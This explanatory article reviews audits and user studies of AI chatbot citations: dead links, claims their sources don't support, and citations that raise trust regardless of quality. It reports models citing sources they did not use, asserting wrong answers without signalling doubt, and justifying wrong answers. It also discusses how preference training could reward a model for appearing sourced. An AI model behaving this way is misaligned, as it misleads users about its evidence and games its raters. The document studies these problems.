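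An answer with a high QUIP-Score repeats wording from the training data, but the score doesn't identify a source. The same words may occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have learned the fact from other documents that word it differently. The wording could also come from a novel or an advertisement, which would raise the same problem as the Red Bull example.

ContextCite's approach is much harder to apply to training data. A researcher can delete a sentence from the model's input and rerun the model in seconds, but deleting a document from the training data requires retraining the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues adapted their method from earlier research that traced a model's predictions to individual training examples by fitting the same kind of simple formula. The earlier method estimates which examples influenced a prediction, but it doesn't train the model to name them.

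Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or give no citation. Most training methods described so far would penalize this, because citation recall counts an uncited claim as a failure. A model can score better by finding and citing a page that agrees with the answer it gave from memory.

### When an unfaithful citation is good enough

For most simple facts, such as the year a film came out, a citation is good enough if the source supports the claim and readers can open and understand it. A citation added after the model writes the claim might even be reassuring, because the source matches what the model remembered. But that agreement is weak evidence if the model searched for a page that agreed and would have ignored one that didn't.

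An unfaithful citation is inadequate when the reader relies on the model to have taken the source into account. Suppose a doctor gives a model a patient's notes and a long guideline and asks which of two treatments suits the patient. The model recommends one and cites a paragraph of the guideline that supports it in general. If the recommendation came from similar cases in the model's training data, it may not account for something in the notes that rules the treatment out. The doctor could check the cited paragraph without discovering this.

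Faithfulness also matters to whoever maintains the documents. A company that replaces an outdated refund policy in its document store expects its chatbot's answers to change. They will if the chatbot was relying on the old document, but a chatbot that learned the old policy in training and only attached the document as a citation may keep giving customers the old answer while citing the new policy.

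## How reliable are the citations of deployed chatbots?

Audits of chatbots can measure how often the citations support the claims, or whether access to sources makes the same model more accurate. A chatbot can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, on short factual questions in early 2026. *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that about 91% of the overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% gave the right answer and cited text that supported every claim.

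### Do the links lead to a real page?

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, distinguishes three requirements for a cited source: it exists, it supports the specific claim, and it is good enough for what the reader wants to do. Most audits of chatbots concern the first two, while Vykopal and colleagues' credibility ratings bear on the third.

In early 2025, many chatbots couldn't reliably cite a real page. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, at Columbia University, took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave a passage from each article to eight AI search tools, for 1,600 queries in total. Each tool had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

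CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that AI search tools asked to identify articles got more than 60% of the queries wrong. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. Grok 3's answers to 200 queries included 154 citations that led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer.

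This test measured whether a tool could find a known article, not whether its citations supported its claims. It was also hard because some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, in which case the right response was to decline. But it exposed a basic fault in these tools, which could write a web address without having retrieved the page. The software around WebGPT and GopherCite, by contrast, let the model quote only from text it had been given.

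Dead links have become much rarer since the Tow Center's test, in which more than half of Gemini's responses cited fabricated or broken addresses. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models, and at least 94% of the links worked for each of the 11 commercial ones. The two tests used tasks too different to measure the improvement exactly, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

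### News answers judged by journalists

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers ordinary questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. To rate sourcing, they judged whether the cited sources supported the claims in each answer.

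| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |
| All four | 31% | 45% |

Gemini accounts for much of the overall figure. Without it, 18% of answers would have a significant sourcing problem. Besides answers whose sources don't support their claims, this category includes answers with no sources and answers that name an organization without linking to the article. Both of these problems were most common in Gemini's answers.

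The questions also differed from what most people type. Each began with a request for the broadcaster's own material, such as "Use BBC News sources where possible". Assistants sometimes wrongly replied that the broadcaster had published nothing on the subject.

In one of the failures the journalists described, ChatGPT answered a question about China's exports with many figures that neither of its two sources contained. In another, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them, and one of the others was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

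In another case, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The lack of coverage on the site doesn't support that claim.

The assistants had improved a little since a similar BBC study a few months earlier. The share of answers in the BBC's sample with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The EBU doesn't seem to have published a newer round by July 2026. It was still citing the 2025 figures that month in a call for regulation (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

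### Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending American searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into separate claims, about 13 in each, and compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of 98,020 claims | Example |
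|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a source gives this time for 2025) |
| Sources conflict | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (one source says 2023) |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the sources describe a flyby) |
| Absent | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

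The last three rows add up to 11.0%, which *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reported in November as "one out of every nine". Contradicted claims are the most worrying, because the overview cites a page that contains different information. A reader would have to open the page to notice, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

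The true rate could be lower than 11%. Xu and colleagues didn't fetch pages from social media and video sites, so they couldn't see whether those pages supported a claim. If those pages supported every absent or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Weather pages caused a similar problem because they had often changed by the time the researchers fetched them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category were supported, compared with 95% in health, the highest of any category.

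The rate could also be higher. Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 of each kind. They agreed with all 60 verdicts that a claim had failed, but with only 38 of the 40 verdicts that a claim had support. The two errors may have been minor, such as labeling loose support as direct. But if both claims were unsupported, and so were 5% of all the claims that passed, the overall rate would be about 15%.

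Some of the standards were lenient too. The claim about the Oscars counted as supported, although an ordinary person might not accept a time from the previous year's ceremony as support. Because the judge read all the cited pages together, it didn't matter whether a citation was next to the claim it supported.

### One product, two very different rates

Webb found that the cited text supported 67% of the claims in AI Overviews. The 33% failure rate was three times the rate Xu and colleagues found. Oumi had run its tests only a month or two earlier, in February 2026, according to The Decoder.

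Much of the gap probably arises because the two teams compared the claims with different text. A citation in an AI Overview often links to a particular passage on a page. Oumi checked the claims against these passages alone, and discarded overviews with any other kind of citation. If the supporting sentence was in the next paragraph, the claim failed Oumi's test but could pass Xu and colleagues'. Which standard is more suitable depends on whether a reader only glances at the linked passage or is willing to search the page.

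The questions also differed: Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions from OpenAI, whereas half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sports. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Oumi also has an interest in finding a problem, since it sells tools for building models that check claims and used its own model as the judge.

The two audits' results are much closer when measured by whole overviews. In Xu and colleagues' data, 42% of overviews had support for every claim. In Oumi's, 39% met that standard and also gave the right answer. Oumi's overviews contained only about three claims each, so they had fewer chances to include an unsupported one.

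Oumi also compared two versions of the product on the same 158 questions. When Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but answers that were both right and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Among the right answers, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to 60%. The fall in wrong answers could be due to chance in a sample this small, but Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers* reports that accuracy also rose on Oumi's larger set of questions, from 85% to 91%. Google's summaries therefore seem to have become more accurate but harder to verify.

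### Medical answers, by the statement or by the response

The choice between counting claims and counting answers has also caused confusion about medical citations. SourceCheckup is an automated system that writes medical questions, collects chatbots' answers, splits them into statements and checks each statement against the cited sources. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) introduced the system and used it to test five models on 1,200 questions. GPT-4 did the checking and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The final version of the paper is *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Communications*.

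Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses contained something that the cited sources didn't fully support. Xu and colleagues repeat this range as a share of statements, which would be a far worse result. Suppose that a response makes five statements and that the sources support each with probability $q$, independently of the others. The share of responses with at least one failure is

$$1-q^5$$

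This reaches 50% when $q$ is 0.87 and 90% when $q$ is 0.63. Under these assumptions, the same chatbots would fail on 13% to 37% of their statements.

The models are also old, and included GPT-4 with retrieval, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro, according to docslounge's *How Accurate Are Large Language Models at Citing Medical Literature?* The results are good evidence that early chatbots often cited medical sources badly, but we can infer little from them about the chatbots patients use now.

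### Reports from deep research agents

Deep research agents make many more claims than ordinary chatbots and draw on many more pages. Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers built one such agent and ran it with 14 models on research questions from two public benchmarks. Software split each report into sentences, matched them with citations, fetched the cited pages and tested whether the links worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

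The table gives the results for seven of the models:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Passes fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

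GPT-5.4 had the best links of all, but fewer than half of its cited claims passed the fact check. A link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page contains the claim.

Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and below the small Haiku 4.5. The three open models in the test usually failed to produce a report with valid citations at all, succeeding on only 17% to 40% of the questions.

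### How far to trust the fact check

The fact-check score, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited page supports a claim. A claim fails if the page contradicts it or doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain. A true claim with a poor citation therefore counts as a failure. In AI Overviews, claims the page didn't mention were 2.6 times as common as claims it contradicted, so a 48% pass rate does not mean that 52% of the claims are false.

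Counting a claim as unsupported when it is absent from the cited page is the right rule, as long as the judge is given the whole page. For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't say whether the fact check used the same limit. If it did, any claim that depended on the later part of a long article would have failed, even if the article supported it.

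The way the software matches sentences with citations can also lower the score. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the preceding sentences that have no citation of their own. Models do often cite this way, but they also write uncited introductions and add facts from memory. If a paragraph has four sentences and a single citation at the end that supports only the last one, the pass rate is 25%. A model that leaves more sentences uncited will tend to score worse under this rule, so some of the gap between models may reflect citation style.

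The judge's accuracy is also unclear. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with the reviewers. Leung and colleagues' tests of such judges suggest that this one could have been lenient enough to raise the pass rates or strict enough to lower them.

Each model may have been tested on only 30 questions, rather than the 130 the paper describes. All 14 success rates fit 30 questions. Pixtral Large, for example, produced cited reports for 16.7% of its questions, which is 5 out of 30 but doesn't match any whole number out of 130. With so few reports, gaps of a few points between models mean little, but the 29-point gap between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 is too large to dismiss.

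These results are for frontier models in the researchers' own agent, not for products such as ChatGPT's deep research. The agent's prompt required a citation format and a minimum amount of searching. Commercial products have their own prompts and sometimes extra steps, such as the separate agent that adds citations in Anthropic's Research feature. The results are good evidence that a citation's link can work even when the source poorly supports the claim, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to any product.

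### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that the agent could make. The table gives the share of cited claims that passed the fact check:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
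| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every setting, more than 92% of the links worked and more than 92% of the pages were relevant. The researchers attribute the decline to information overload. A model that has read dozens of pages on one subject has more chances to mix up what each page contains, or to merge facts from several pages into a sentence that none of them supports.

Overload is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. An agent that searches more will probably write a longer report with more specific claims, which are harder to support than general ones. If it also writes more uncited sentences for each citation, the matching rule will lower its score even if every citation is good. A better test would give the model the same useful pages each time, vary the number of other pages, and ask for a report of fixed length.

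The paper gives no sample sizes for this experiment, but the percentages limit what they could be. For GPT-5.4 with two tool calls, the smallest sample that fits is 14, with 11 passes. For Opus 4.6, it is 5 with two calls (4 passes) and 19 with 150 calls (11 passes). If the samples were this small, Opus's lower pass rate with 150 calls could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for GPT-5.4 is stronger. Its results with 10 and 150 calls must be based on at least 98 and 120 cited claims, respectively, and a fall from 46% to 17% is very unlikely to be chance in samples of that size. But GPT-5.4 passed 48% of the time in the main comparison, where the frontier models made 73 to 211 tool calls, and never more than 37% of the time in this experiment with 70 calls or more. The scores therefore depend a lot on something other than search depth, perhaps the choice of questions.

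If the effect is real, rewarding a model for searching during training would be counterproductive beyond a certain point, so it is sensible that DeepRubric's small bonus for tool calls stops at six. The results don't show that users should prefer agents that search less, because the researchers measured only the quality of the citations, not whether longer searches found better answers.

### Why these rates can't be ranked together

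It would be easy to conclude from these audits that AI Overviews, with 11% of claims unsupported, are more reliable than deep research agents. But the audits counted different things:

| Audit | Period of data | What counts as one case | Evidence used | Judge | Cases that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | published 2025 | a response | cited sources | GPT-4 | 50–90% |
| CJR | February 2025 | an article to identify | the original article | people | over 60% |
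| EBU | May–June 2025 | a response | sources given | journalists | 31% |
| Webb | February 2026 | a claim | linked passages | Oumi's model | 33% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | a claim | all cited pages, except social media | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% |
| Onweller and colleagues | published 2026 | a sentence and its citation | the cited page | a language model | 23–61% for commercial models |

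The scoring rules alone can make a huge difference. Suppose that an answer has four sentences. Sentence 2 cites page A, which supports only that sentence. Sentence 4 cites page B, which supports sentences 1 and 4. Sentences 1 and 3 have no citations, and neither page supports sentence 3. A perfect judge would score this answer as follows:

| Rule | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Does each citation support the sentence it is attached to? | 0 of 2 | 0% |
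| Do the cited pages, taken together, support each sentence? | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Does each citation support its sentence and the uncited ones before it? | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Do the cited pages support the whole answer? | 1 of 1 | 100% |

Liu and colleagues measured citation precision with the rule in the top row. Xu and colleagues used the 25% rule, Onweller and colleagues used the 50% rule, and SourceCheckup's figure for responses is closest to the 100% rule. The same chatbot responses could therefore score very high or very low, depending on the rule.

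Most of these audits also asked each question only once. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and people scored the answers. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the models attributed claims to sources inconsistently and that some presented outdated information as current. In a few cases, they gave clearly inconsistent answers to the same question. An audit that asks each question once can't detect such inconsistency, and its result for any single question might not hold the next day.

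Full Fact's study is among the most recent, but it doesn't report how often citations support the claims they're attached to. Its transparency score covers citing good sources, admitting uncertainty and separating fact from opinion, so a chatbot could score well without supporting each of its claims.

The newest models Onweller and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. Their successors may cite much better, but neither general progress nor higher accuracy is enough to show that they do. Google's summaries became less well supported when the underlying model improved, and Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced.

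### Does search make the same model more accurate?

The cleanest way to measure the benefit of search is to ask one model the same questions with search on and off, and count the right answers. In DeVerna and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, search helped OpenAI's models, which often found PolitiFact's own article, but it didn't help Google's models. The gain therefore depends on whether the answer is online and whether the system finds it.

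On SimpleQA, about 9% of the AI Overviews based on Gemini 3 were wrong. Particle.news also mentions an internal Google test in which 28% of Gemini 3's outputs were incorrect. The two results are not a controlled comparison, so the 19-point difference can't be credited to search. That would require both tests to have used the same questions and grading, and the internal test to have switched search off and changed nothing else.

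Comparisons over time have a similar problem, because search can also make a model answer more often. The EBU quotes research by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of websites, on how chatbots respond to false claims in the news. NewsGuard found that between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots adopted web search, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to 0% and the rate of false information nearly doubled.

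That doesn't necessarily mean that search made the chatbots less useful. Here are some made-up numbers per hundred questions:

| | Declined | False | Right | Right, among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before search | 31 | 20 | 49 | 71% |
| After search | 0 | 38 | 62 | 62% |

False answers nearly doubled, but correct answers also increased. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a false answer does, as with GopherCite's threshold for declining to answer. The models also changed during the year, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the difference was due to search.

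To isolate the effect of citation training, researchers have to keep the search system and the base model the same and change only what the training rewards or demonstrates about citations. Even a perfectly controlled comparison of search on and off wouldn't isolate it, because turning on search also gives the model relevant text to read, and the model may have learned to write queries and use what it finds as well as cite it. A system that searched and then hid its citations might be just as accurate.

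A few of the training experiments come close to this, but their results conflict. Learning to cite made answers less accurate in Yu and colleagues' experiment and left accuracy on expert questions unchanged in Huang and colleagues'. Rewarding citations made the search agent in *Chaining the Evidence* more accurate.

The difference may come from what each model could do to earn the reward. Yu and colleagues' model received its passages in advance, so learning to cite couldn't lead it to better evidence. The search agent had to find its own pages, so the citation reward encouraged further searching.

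## Do citations help people judge an answer?

Citations are supposed to let readers catch a model's mistakes. If the source is a short quotation shown beside the claim, as in GopherCite, checking the claim should take only seconds. But this works only if people check, and Nakano and colleagues worried that people might rely on WebGPT even when it was wrong. WebGPT made false statements less often than GPT-3, but its answers also looked more authoritative, partly because of their citations, and people tend to defer to automated systems, a tendency called automation bias.

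The harm from wrong answers depends on how often a model gives them and how often people believe them. Suppose a model without citations gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and users believe half of those answers, so they end up with 10 false beliefs. If citation training cuts the errors to 15 but users now believe 80% of them, they end up with 12 false beliefs.

### Do citations raise trust?

Glaese and colleagues had people hold 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a baseline that showed no evidence. People rated the AI as trustworthy or very trustworthy after 69% of the conversations with Sparrow and 54% of those with the baseline. The extra trust seems deserved, since some of the researchers fact-checked the conversations and rated 63% of Sparrow's replies as fully true, compared with 44% of the baseline's. Because the baseline also lacked Sparrow's fine-tuning and reranking, we can't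 tell how much of the trust came from the evidence.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, varied only the citations. Each of 303 people typed in ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences with no citations, one or five. Some people got links to pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got links from a different participant's question. The citations were numbers in brackets, and the web address appeared only when someone moved the mouse over them.

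On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. After adjusting for demographics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13.

The difference of 0.13 behind Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations increase trust could easily be chance. Much of the gap between valid and random citations was probably due to chance differences between the groups, because people moved the mouse over a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. For the other 90%, the two kinds looked identical. To produce the whole gap, the people who looked would have had to rate answers with random citations nearly three points lower, but they gave them 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. The clearer result is that a bare number in brackets makes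 people trust an answer slightly more, although the analysis overstates the certainty by treating each person's ten ratings as independent.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) gives stronger evidence about the effect of bad links. Li and Aral showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules, and randomly added reference links for some participants. The links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, regardless of whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The effect was larger for people with less education.

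Li and Aral also tried highlighting the parts of an answer in which the model had high or low confidence, and both kinds of highlighting reduced trust. A company that wants users to trust its chatbot therefore has a reason to add links, whatever their quality, and to leave out signs of uncertainty.

### Do people prefer citations that support the claim?

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where people put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected about 12,650 votes in seven weeks. They then fitted the same preference formula that WebGPT's reward model uses, but with simple features of the answers, such as the number of citations, helping to determine the score:

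| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.334 | 58% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Claims with a supporting citation | 0.29 | 57% |
| Claims with an irrelevant citation | 0.27 | 57% |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | not significant | – |

The units are normalized differences between the two answers, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last three rows come from about 800 conversations in which a language model compared each claim with the page it cited.

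Voters favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones. This correlation may not mean that the citations themselves caused the preference. Answers with more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, and voters may have liked the extra content without looking at the sources. Some "irrelevant" citations were near misses, where the claim went slightly beyond the source. But there is no sign that voters penalized answers for citations that didn't support their claims.

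In another test, Miroyan and colleagues hid the citations and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search on a general chat site. The version with search won 143 votes and lost 156, with 245 ties. On the search site, where voters could see citations, models with search beat Gemini without search by 126 votes to 90. Visible citations may explain part of that advantage, but people also ask different questions on the two sites. For simple factual questions, the version with search won even when voters couldn't see its citations, so its answers were probably better too.

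### How often do people open the sources?

The best data on everyday behaviour come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their 68,879 different Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. Users clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

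Pew had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and it recorded only the first three sources in each summary. It will have missed some clicks on sources, but checking could be common only if it missed nearly all of them. The fall from 15% to 8% is harder to interpret, because summaries appear more often for questions and long searches, which may lead to fewer clicks even without a summary.

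People may check chatbots' sources somewhat more often. In a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked on them about 12% of the time, the highest rates of any system. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems whose references were less accurate.

People describe themselves as more careful than the low click rates suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verify its answers some of the time, and only 14 people said they always do. These figures are compatible with the click rates, because someone who checks one answer in fifty still verifies "some of the time", and because the most common way of checking was to look for more information online, which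 wouldn't count as a click on a citation.

### Does reading the evidence make people more accurate?

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how well people judge answers when they do look at the evidence. They gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and another saw an explanation written by a language model.

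| Evidence | Time per judgement | Judgements correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 41% | 2% |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the share of answers each group accepted and the share it judged correctly. The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. People who read an AI explanation accepted most of the wrong answers. The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, and it often did so even when the answer was wrong.

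People who read the paragraphs took over a quarter less time than those who read the full article, and caught wrong answers about as well. They also rejected more right answers, perhaps because the paragraphs left out something they needed. For answers that summarized or listed several things, people may have been slightly less accurate with the paragraphs than with the full article, but the difference could be due to chance.

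This is good evidence that short passages make checking faster without making it much worse. It doesn't show whether people would bother to check, because Irons and colleagues excluded participants who mostly ignored the evidence. Checking every claim may also be too slow to expect of people. At 33 seconds per claim, checking an AI Overview with 13 claims, the average in Xu and colleagues' audit, would take about seven minutes.

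Irons and colleagues had no group without evidence, so they couldn't measure how much evidence helps. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) included such a group in its test of a chatbot that analyses data. The chatbot's citations open a window with the steps and results behind a claim. People who got citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation. But the cited evidence was the chatbot's own analysis, which is easier to match to a claim than a long web page is.

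Results are less encouraging when people don't have to read the sources. In *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), people who searched for answers to health questions were right less often when the AI Overview was wrong, and they visited few pages. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a single chatbot reply, which for some people included icons for its sources. The icons and other indicators had only small effects on people's impressions, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the reply was correct.

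Warren and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kim and others, in which sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI, but they still sometimes relied on it when it was wrong.

### What does preference training learn from raters?

Citations can influence raters as well as other readers. If raters prefer answers that look sourced but don't read the sources, preference training will teach the model to make its answers look sourced.

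The formula Miroyan and colleagues fitted is in effect a very simple reward model. It gives a claim with an irrelevant citation almost the same score as one with a supporting citation (0.27 against 0.29). Irrelevant pages are much easier to find, so a model trained on these scores would learn to cite more without learning much about whether the sources support its claims. It would also learn to prefer some odd sources, because voters slightly favoured answers that cited social media and community blogs and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia.

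Miroyan and colleagues didn't train a model this way, so this is a prediction. They suggest using the votes they collected to train reward models, possibly combined with objective measures such as whether citations support the claims they're attached to. Combining the two seems important because votes from ordinary users are plentiful and cheap to collect, and a company could easily train on them alone.

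WebGPT's training seems to have improved more than the appearance of its answers. When Nakano and colleagues compared its answers with the highest-voted ones from Reddit, they removed the citations and hired new raters who hadn't seen the detailed instructions. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Developers could also hide citations in some training comparisons to find out how much the citations sway raters.

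### Can training reward support instead of appearance?

One remedy is to put a verbatim quotation beside each claim, as GopherCite does. The experiment by Irons and colleagues partly tests this, with good results. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users, who tended to prefer excerpts to plain links because excerpts took less effort to check. But in the Irons experiment, software chose the paragraphs by matching words. A model trained on human preferences might cherry-pick instead, and the experiment didn't test whether people can spot a misleading choice.

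Developers can also have raters judge whether the evidence supports a reply before they state a preference, as GopherCite's and Sparrow's raters did. When Glaese and colleagues evaluated the finished Sparrow, they also had raters compare three replies at a time, partly to keep them from getting into the habit of always picking the one with evidence. Neither team reports collecting the same preferences without first asking about support, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A simple test would be to attach irrelevant citations to some replies and see whether raters who judge support first are more likely to reject those replies.

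Separate support checks have been tested more thoroughly as a training method. Unlike Search Arena's voters, the automatic checker in Huang and colleagues' experiments penalized irrelevant citations, and the model's citations improved. The experiments measured the citations but not how well readers judged the answers. Still, unlike quotations, which help only people who read them, better-supported answers can also help people who never open a source.
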